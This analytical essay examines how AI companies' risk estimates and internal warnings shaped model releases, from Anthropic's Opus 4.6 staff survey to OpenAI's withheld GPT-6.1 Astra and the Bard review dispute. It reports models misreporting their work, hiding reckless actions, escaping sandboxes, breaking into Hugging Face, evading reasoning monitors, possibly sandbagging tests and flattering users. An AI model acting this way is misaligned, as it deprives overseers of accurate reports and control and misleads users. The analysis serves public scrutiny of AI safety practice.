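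Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that their models were safe, but caution also required fairly little sacrifice. If the alarm was false, the company had added unnecessary filters and blocked some legitimate questions, but it still had a product to sell. In the same way, an uncertain tsunami estimate could have justified watertight doors at Fukushima without justifying a shutdown. The two releases are therefore good evidence of how companies treat doubt when they can respond by adding a filter, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they had to cancel a launch.

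### A staff survey in place of a test

It was harder to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had reached one of the company's thresholds. The threshold, AI R&D-4, applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It is hard to test for a whole job, so Anthropic had used shorter research and programming tasks to rule the ability out. A model that fails these tasks presumably can't do the job, but one that passes them might not be able to either. Opus 4.6 scored above the cutoff on most of them.

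Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says the company then relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reports that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5.

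METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, later saw the questions. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven of the 16 employees chose it at first. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more sceptical of the model on reflection. After the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, and the other never answered the question directly.

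A chance below 50% is little reassurance. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the survey would have produced a unanimous all-clear.

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers also biases the result. Suppose four of the 16 employees really think the model will meet the threshold, and a quarter of both the believers and the sceptics misread the question. Three of the four believers answer "likely", and so do three of the 12 sceptics, by mistake. If the company contacts these six and corrects the misunderstandings, the count falls to three instead of four, because nobody contacts the believer who answered "unlikely" by mistake. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five. It found no sign of strong pressure and called the follow-up a minor issue.

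METR also objected to the framing, because the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The judgments of 16 colleagues are also not independent, because people who work together tend to make the same errors, as the traders in Google's prediction markets did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, said groupthink and professional pressure were possible, although he did not expect the model to be dangerous. In the same post, Peter Wildeford complained that outside testers had no time for meaningful tests.

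METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of public use when it released the model, so it made its decision on a weaker case than METR could make in April. METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

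Staff surveys still have value, because employees use the models in their daily work and notice failures that short tests miss. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either letting respondents give any percentage or adding an option such as "<1% chance". If Anthropic also repeated the survey with each model, it could learn which of its employees forecast well.

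As a precaution against its own uncertainty, Anthropic promised after Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold at which its rules required one. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch and too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review

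On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic did not plan a general release because wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic did not base this decision on a requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

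Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks, since 24 February, the day the company replaced its pledge to pause. Its risk report for that month covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. During those weeks, there was no published estimate of the risk from the strongest model in use at Anthropic.

Anthropic added a new internal check before staff could use Mythos Preview widely for tasks in which it acts on its own. The company spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An online summary of the system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists about a dozen quick checks. Reviewers tested whether the model would try to copy itself out of the company and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff.

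A day of checks can catch common faults but easily misses rare ones. Suppose a model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks. Reviewers who watch it do 5,000 tasks have a 39% chance of seeing this happen, while staff who give it a million tasks will see it about 100 times. Anthropic observed rare faults in testing and early internal use. In a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, it describes the model taking reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, seemingly hiding that it had done so. IST reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Internal use served as a longer test and exposed Anthropic's own systems to the risk first.

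Within about two months Anthropic was selling a model of this class to the public. In June it released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical work. The same arrangement applies to the 5.2 versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

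### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it might have reached the highest danger level in the company's framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's |
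| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release, with limits on hacking help |

OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the first warning, before it had proof. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

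OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have met those flaws in its training data. OpenAI built a new test rather than use this doubt to dismiss the score. The new test used 20 serious flaws in part of the Chrome browser that had become public only between June and August. Astra did well on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

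The warning's effect on the release date is harder to measure. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced an earlier date for comparison. The two-week pause in training followed a different event, in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards is easier to question, because within the same few weeks the company set the standard for a Critical model and declared that it had met it. Outsiders learned of the designation and the verdict together, two days before the launch, and could not read the system card until the launch.

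GPT-6 Astra achieved one of its more impressive results on a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The clarification was honest, but it would have been more useful before OpenAI decided to release the model.

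OpenAI also got a plainly bad result for one of its protections, the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and stop suspicious actions. It found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day and released the model, noting that Astra was also less likely to break safety restrictions. That may be a good enough reason, but it relies on alignment tests, and a model that can hide its reasoning is harder to test.

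OpenAI did restrict the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got Astra first, with paying customers to follow within days. The general-release version helped with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but would not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

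### A higher risk estimate and no delay

Anthropic's test models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but in mid-August the company argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports. On 1 September, the day OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The company released both models even though it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", an increase it attributes in the card to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

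A low risk may well be acceptable, but outsiders can't tell how much the estimate changed. The risk rose a hundredfold if "very low" means 1 in 100,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000, but only doubled if they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. The labels are easy to confuse even inside the company. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

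Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In May 2025, Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards because it was uncertain whether a model had reached a lower threshold. Its doubt may have been smaller this time, but outsiders cannot compare the two cases without numbers.

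The estimate stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, after tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Anthropic had put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which would be a large improvement. But the new model also said more often than any recent Claude model before it that it suspected it was in a test, so its good behaviour there is a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

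### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off with laziness, in which a model that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps going may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

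This is the clearest case in which a company's own tests stopped a release, but little is known about the standard the model had to meet. Jain's complaints concern the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern ability. Good behaviour may have been one of the safeguards OpenAI required for a Critical model, but the company did not say what result would have been good enough. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause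 harm.

Withholding an update cost OpenAI less than withholding a new flagship would have, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It also released a replacement fairly soon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months later.

GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. On an internal test with recent Chrome flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on hacking help, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

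OpenAI also admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is very similar to one of the two faults for which it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the withheld model, but OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard for release.

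### Which estimates changed a release

An estimate can stop a release, delay it, reshape it through safeguards or limits on access, or merely accompany it.

| Model | The company's estimate | Rule it triggered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | A longer wait and quieter publicity would reduce racing | None | Accompanied |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with weapons | Stricter safeguards as a precaution | Reshaped |
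| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might be High in biology | Safeguards for High, as a precaution | Reshaped |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Short tests could no longer rule out automated research | A judgement on whether it had crossed AI R&D-4 | Accompanied |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could find and exploit unknown flaws | None | Reshaped, with access for partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in hacking | Safeguards during development and before release | Delayed and reshaped |
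| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Misalignment risk up from "very low" to "low" | Disclosure and an explanation | Accompanied |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work | An unpublished "bar" | Stopped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical in hacking, High in self-improvement, weaker at reporting obstacles | Safeguards for those levels | Reshaped |

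The two strictest decisions, on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, did not follow from any published threshold. Someone who had read only the companies' frameworks would have expected more safeguards in both cases, rather than the decisions the companies made. This is mildly encouraging about the people who made the decisions but less so about the frameworks, since a company that goes beyond its rules at its own discretion can just as easily stop doing so.

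Companies' responses also seem to depend on the kind of danger. When a model could help with weapons or hacking, the company could block dangerous requests and still sell access for other uses. Filtering requests can't prevent a race between developers, and it is hard to see how it would address automated research inside the company. Companies mostly released their estimates of those dangers along with the model. They may find it easier to take a warning seriously when they can respond to it without giving up the launch.

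A company may hold a model back for reasons other than caution. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit. Such a company could cite safety while its own staff kept using the model, often with fewer restrictions and less outside scrutiny than a public release would bring. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

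### Results that stay inside the company

All these histories rely on what companies chose to publish or could not keep secret. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Without that report, the public might have learned nothing about the model until a later version replaced it. Companies may have cancelled other models after bad test results without disclosing it, in which case their tests stop more releases than is publicly known. They may also have overruled warnings and left them out of their system cards, in which case they are less careful than they appear.

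When nobody estimates a risk, there is even less of a record. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, while METR had GPT-5 for only three weeks, though OpenAI itself may have tested it for longer. A company that cuts its testing from six months to three weeks will probably find fewer problems, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because the model is safer.

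A completed test can miss a danger that another test would catch. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed slightly worse results than before at the High level and a little progress at the Critical level. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did badly on purpose. This is only a guess, but OpenAI did find more signs that this model could tell when it was being tested. Without Sequitur's tests, readers of the system card would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

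The question that OpenAI put to its forecasters in 2023 may have disappeared in the same way. By September 2026, racing between developers was a much more obvious concern, and a forecast of how Astra's release would affect it would have been very useful. OpenAI may have commissioned one and kept it private, or may not have commissioned one at all.

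## Insider accounts, leaked messages and company post-mortems

Employees reveal some of what AI companies leave out of their system cards when they talk to reporters, resign in public or testify in court. They can describe the drafts and arguments behind a release, which companies rarely publish. But many are anonymous or have fallen out with their employer, and the employer usually disputes part of the story.

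### The edited review of Bard

In March 2023 two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group assessed Bard, the chatbot Google was about to launch in response to ChatGPT. They thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements and recommended blocking the release, according to a New York Times investigation that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from the review and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

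Gennai accepts that she changed the review but describes the changes differently. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, quotes her as saying she sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders. They decided a limited launch was appropriate.

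Both accounts could be largely true. Senior leaders reading a review with more hazards and no recommendation would learn more about what could go wrong, but less about how worried the reviewers were. If the leaders didn't know that both reviewers wanted to stop the launch, the review's most important warning had not reached them. Comparing the two drafts would settle much of this, but both news reports rely on people's descriptions of the changes.

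Gennai's point about experiments has some support. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, and a voluntary review can't block a release. But calling Bard an experiment did not make its answers safer. One tester wrote that its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash. Employees also said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive the faults of a product labelled an experiment. If that label also took away the reviewers' right to object, Google weakened its review for a reason unrelated to the danger.

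Google may have loosened its standards as well. It scores products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for launch. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Gennai told her group that a score of 80 or 85% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough, though engineers still needed 100% for child safety. She said Google might not have time for perfection, but a shortage of time doesn't reduce the harm a biased product does. The lower score could still have been a sensible choice of priorities, since a perfect fairness score may be unattainable.

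In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former Google employee repeated the claim about the edited review. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting one person's view. The employee may already have spoken to the Times, in which case the article adds no new witness. The employee also alleged that many of Google's reviewers did not understand the technology, which would give a manager a better reason to correct their drafts. More seriously, the employee alleged that Google later changed its risk assessment to cover risks to the business instead of to users.

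The Times reported a similar case at Microsoft, which added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's ethicists had warned in writing the year before that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Microsoft said it had limited the first release and built filters against harmful content. The newspaper also saw an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email is weak evidence about the Bing decision, because Schillace sent it the month after the launch.

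### OpenAI's safety board in court

OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, witnesses described one occasion when a model reached users before the board had reviewed it and another when Altman allegedly said no review was necessary.

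In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI had released the model or the safety board had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified about the episode but did not think that GPT-4 itself posed a great risk.

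Microsoft's reversal is the strongest evidence here, because a company has little reason to admit to a test that never happened. Microsoft gave the model to users before the review, so the review could not have changed that decision. It is less clear whether OpenAI's executives chose to skip the board or knew that Microsoft had. OpenAI's lawyers responded by getting Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. Her answer may matter to a jury deciding whether to trust Musk, but it is irrelevant to what happened in India.

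Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, discussed a later model in a video deposition, reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* by Peters (2026). She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

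Murati said that the review took place and that she had stopped an attempt to bypass it. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lead lawyer contended in court that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati was in a much better position to know, and a witness who only wanted to damage Altman would have had little reason to mention that the review went ahead.

The lawyer put his version of events to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, who said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that the lawyer's facts were right. His reasoning is still sound, because an executive who avoids a review has neglected it whether or not the model is dangerous.

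The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer listed Murati and three others who had testified that Altman had lied or misled people, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He attributed his brief dismissal by the board in November 2023 to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Miscommunication could also explain the exchange about the safety board, if Kwon gave a qualified answer and Altman took it as permission. Murati could testify that the two men told her different things, but not to what Altman believed.

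Murati's record gives reasons both to believe and to doubt her testimony. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which she complained to Altman about constant panic and pressure to do everything fast. She therefore did not invent her criticism of him for the trial, though the document is too old to confirm a conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. By some accounts, she later supplied much of the material that led the directors to dismiss him. Within days, she was the first to sign a letter attacking their decision, and she now runs a rival company. She also told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", which suggests she was not trying to present herself as a safety campaigner.

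Sarkari Forms reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also testified that he had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Her testimony may not be independent confirmation, because she and the other directors had received information from Murati and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

Murati's intervention ensured that the model went through the board's review, but the review might still have missed a real danger. Another former director, Helen Toner, described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to a live report by Lopatto (2026).

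### A week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation in the Sun Journal reports that testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

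A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but defended the company, agreed with most of this. He said the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do the work, but a week had been enough to complete the tests. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company promised to allow more time in future.

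The fallback plan is better evidence than the party of how OpenAI made the decision. In April the team member had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This let the company keep its launch date and still act on a bad result. The party invitations show that leaders expected the model to pass, but the employees who complained also expected it to pass.

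A fallback plan helps only if testing reveals the problem in time. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a full set of tests would catch 90% of dangerous models, and a hurried set would catch 60%. Ignoring false alarms, a clean result leaves a 0.2% chance of danger after the full tests and 0.8% after the hurried ones. If the team member was right that the week was enough, the short schedule did not add this risk. But his team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, and people who run every test can still miss what is odd about a score if they don't have time to study it.

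If the critics are right, OpenAI did not run its risk model properly. Its leaders knew about the schedule and had planned for it, though it would have been worse if they had mistaken a rushed test for a thorough one. Customers found out about the schedule in July, two months after the launch.

Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, said safety work was rushed to meet launch dates, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests. Their complaints make it more plausible that OpenAI hurried, but don't confirm any detail of that week.

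### Testers' unease about a popular update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users, endorsed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, the update had done well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare how users react to the new and old versions, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these remarks but launched it because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

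OpenAI gave the favourable A/B test results too much weight. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests then measured much the same thing, whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the tests were likely to go well whether or not the model had become more flattering. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery, so only the testers' remarks had much chance of revealing the fault.

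Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind. If users are as likely to prefer a faulty update as a sound one, their preference leaves the risk at 10%. If testers express unease about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, their unease raises the risk to about 31%. A company that simply counted people on each side would find thousands of happy users and a few uneasy testers, and reach the opposite conclusion.

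In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a mild warning, and the testers had not specifically identified flattery. If testers said something similar about half of all updates, acting on it every time would stop many harmless ones. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often testers made such remarks. It did consider the remarks before dismissing them, but it wrongly treated a measure of popularity as evidence against a problem that such a measure could not reveal.

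OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would build evaluations for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try updates early. In September 2026, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which was consistent with its promise about blocking launches.

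A post-mortem doesn't rely on an anonymous source, because the company is describing its own mistake. But OpenAI had little to lose by admitting that the update flattered people, since its users had already noticed. It also chose which internal discussions to describe.

The company could repair this mistake in days. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, argued after resigning in autumn 2026 that OpenAI relies too much on being able to fix mistakes quickly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his Atlantic essay. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that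 it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson's argument is about the company's strategy more than any one override. If OpenAI expects to discover dangers mainly after release, estimates made before release have less influence on its decisions. That approach is reasonable for flattery but poor for a danger that the company could not undo by withdrawing an update.

### Emails before the Hugging Face attack

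On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. The Straits Times carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next also carried it.

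The Times saw the messages, which the employees wrote before the attack, so they are better evidence than a recollection. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees themselves, who spoke anonymously. They also said that workers had raised similar concerns for months and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security reports seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said the company had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the emails in his published remarks. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which might make its editors more eager to publish a damaging story, but OpenAI has its own copies of the messages and could easily expose a misquotation.

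If the report is accurate, the executives dismissed the warning by citing the release date, which may explain why a company accepts a risk but isn't evidence that the monitoring was adequate. They could have said that they had looked at the monitoring and found it sufficient, or that a week's delay wasn't worth it, and the employees could then have challenged that reasoning.

The emails criticised the conditions of the tests but did not predict the attack, and a large company probably receives many such complaints. The Times looked for warnings after the attack, so it was more likely to find these emails than equally worried ones about a test that went well. But the employees wanted closer monitoring, which was a smaller step than cancelling a model. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the agents' breakout went on for months before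 anyone caught it, so there was something for closer monitoring to detect.

Researchers at the security company Hacktron described a similar reception. In July they told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The researchers gave their names, and the Times saw copies of the exchange. Their experience makes the employees' account more believable, though it concerned OpenAI's own computer systems, not its tests of models.

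OpenAI employees told the newspaper that Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not identify the executives who answered the emails. If Altman, the chief executive, never saw them, the warning did not reach the person with final authority over releases, though it had reached people who could improve the monitoring.

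### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Within two weeks of the attack, outsiders were asking whether OpenAI had passed its own limit. Under its framework, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High. Several experts told Nolan (2026), a reporter for Fortune, that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer the question directly but promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee.

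These critics had no inside knowledge and could not see the test results. They worked from the published rules, so anyone can check their reading. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the definition was vague. It requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

OpenAI had a Preparedness team to make such assessments. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

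Both sides describe senior specialists who each handle one kind of danger, so they disagree less than the denial suggests. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves. The two sides differ on whether specialists who share a boss still amount to a team, and OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing who signs the assessments.

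TNW makes a fair case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to oppose a launch their own colleagues are working towards. Somebody also has to add up the risks. If three specialists each accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in their own field, and the dangers are independent, the company has accepted a chance of almost 3%.

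The reorganisation is not itself an override, and nobody has produced a warning that was lost because of it. OpenAI's later decisions count somewhat against the most pessimistic interpretation. The company slowed Astra in August, and in September Jain publicly explained why it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone at the company evidently could still stop a release, though neither decision shows that the new arrangement works better than the old one.

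### Why leaked objections are mostly failed ones

An employee whose objection stops a launch has little reason to call a reporter. Suppose employees at a company raise 100 serious objections, of which managers accept 80 and overrule 20. If one in ten overruled objections leaks, but only one in a hundred accepted ones, about 71% of the leaks will concern overruled objections. At a company with the same leak rates that overrules 80 and accepts 20, the figure is about 98%. The chance that three leaks in a row all concern overruled objections is 36% at the first company and 93% at the second, so such a run is some evidence that a company ignores its staff, but not very strong evidence.

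Successful objections occasionally become public. The Times' 2023 investigation mentions, citing three people, that Google had judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release in 2020, but the article was about how Google had since become less cautious. Murati's story about the safety board became public because of a lawsuit. The trial also brought out emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Courts can obtain evidence from people who would not have volunteered it, which reduces the bias towards dissatisfied people but introduces another, because each side chooses what to show. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

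Fear discourages employees from disclosing overrides. The people who described the GPT-4o tests asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, and TechCrunch reported no connection between them and Robinson's resignation. They could still discourage other employees from talking, so a lack of disclosures from a company may mean that it has fewer problems or that its staff are more afraid.

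The number of sources is also a poor guide to an account's reliability. Two people who heard the same story from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one, and one person who was in the meeting, or one dated email, can be better evidence than a dozen people who describe the mood. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and the Times to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. The two groups may overlap, and most of their members probably had no direct knowledge of the edited review.

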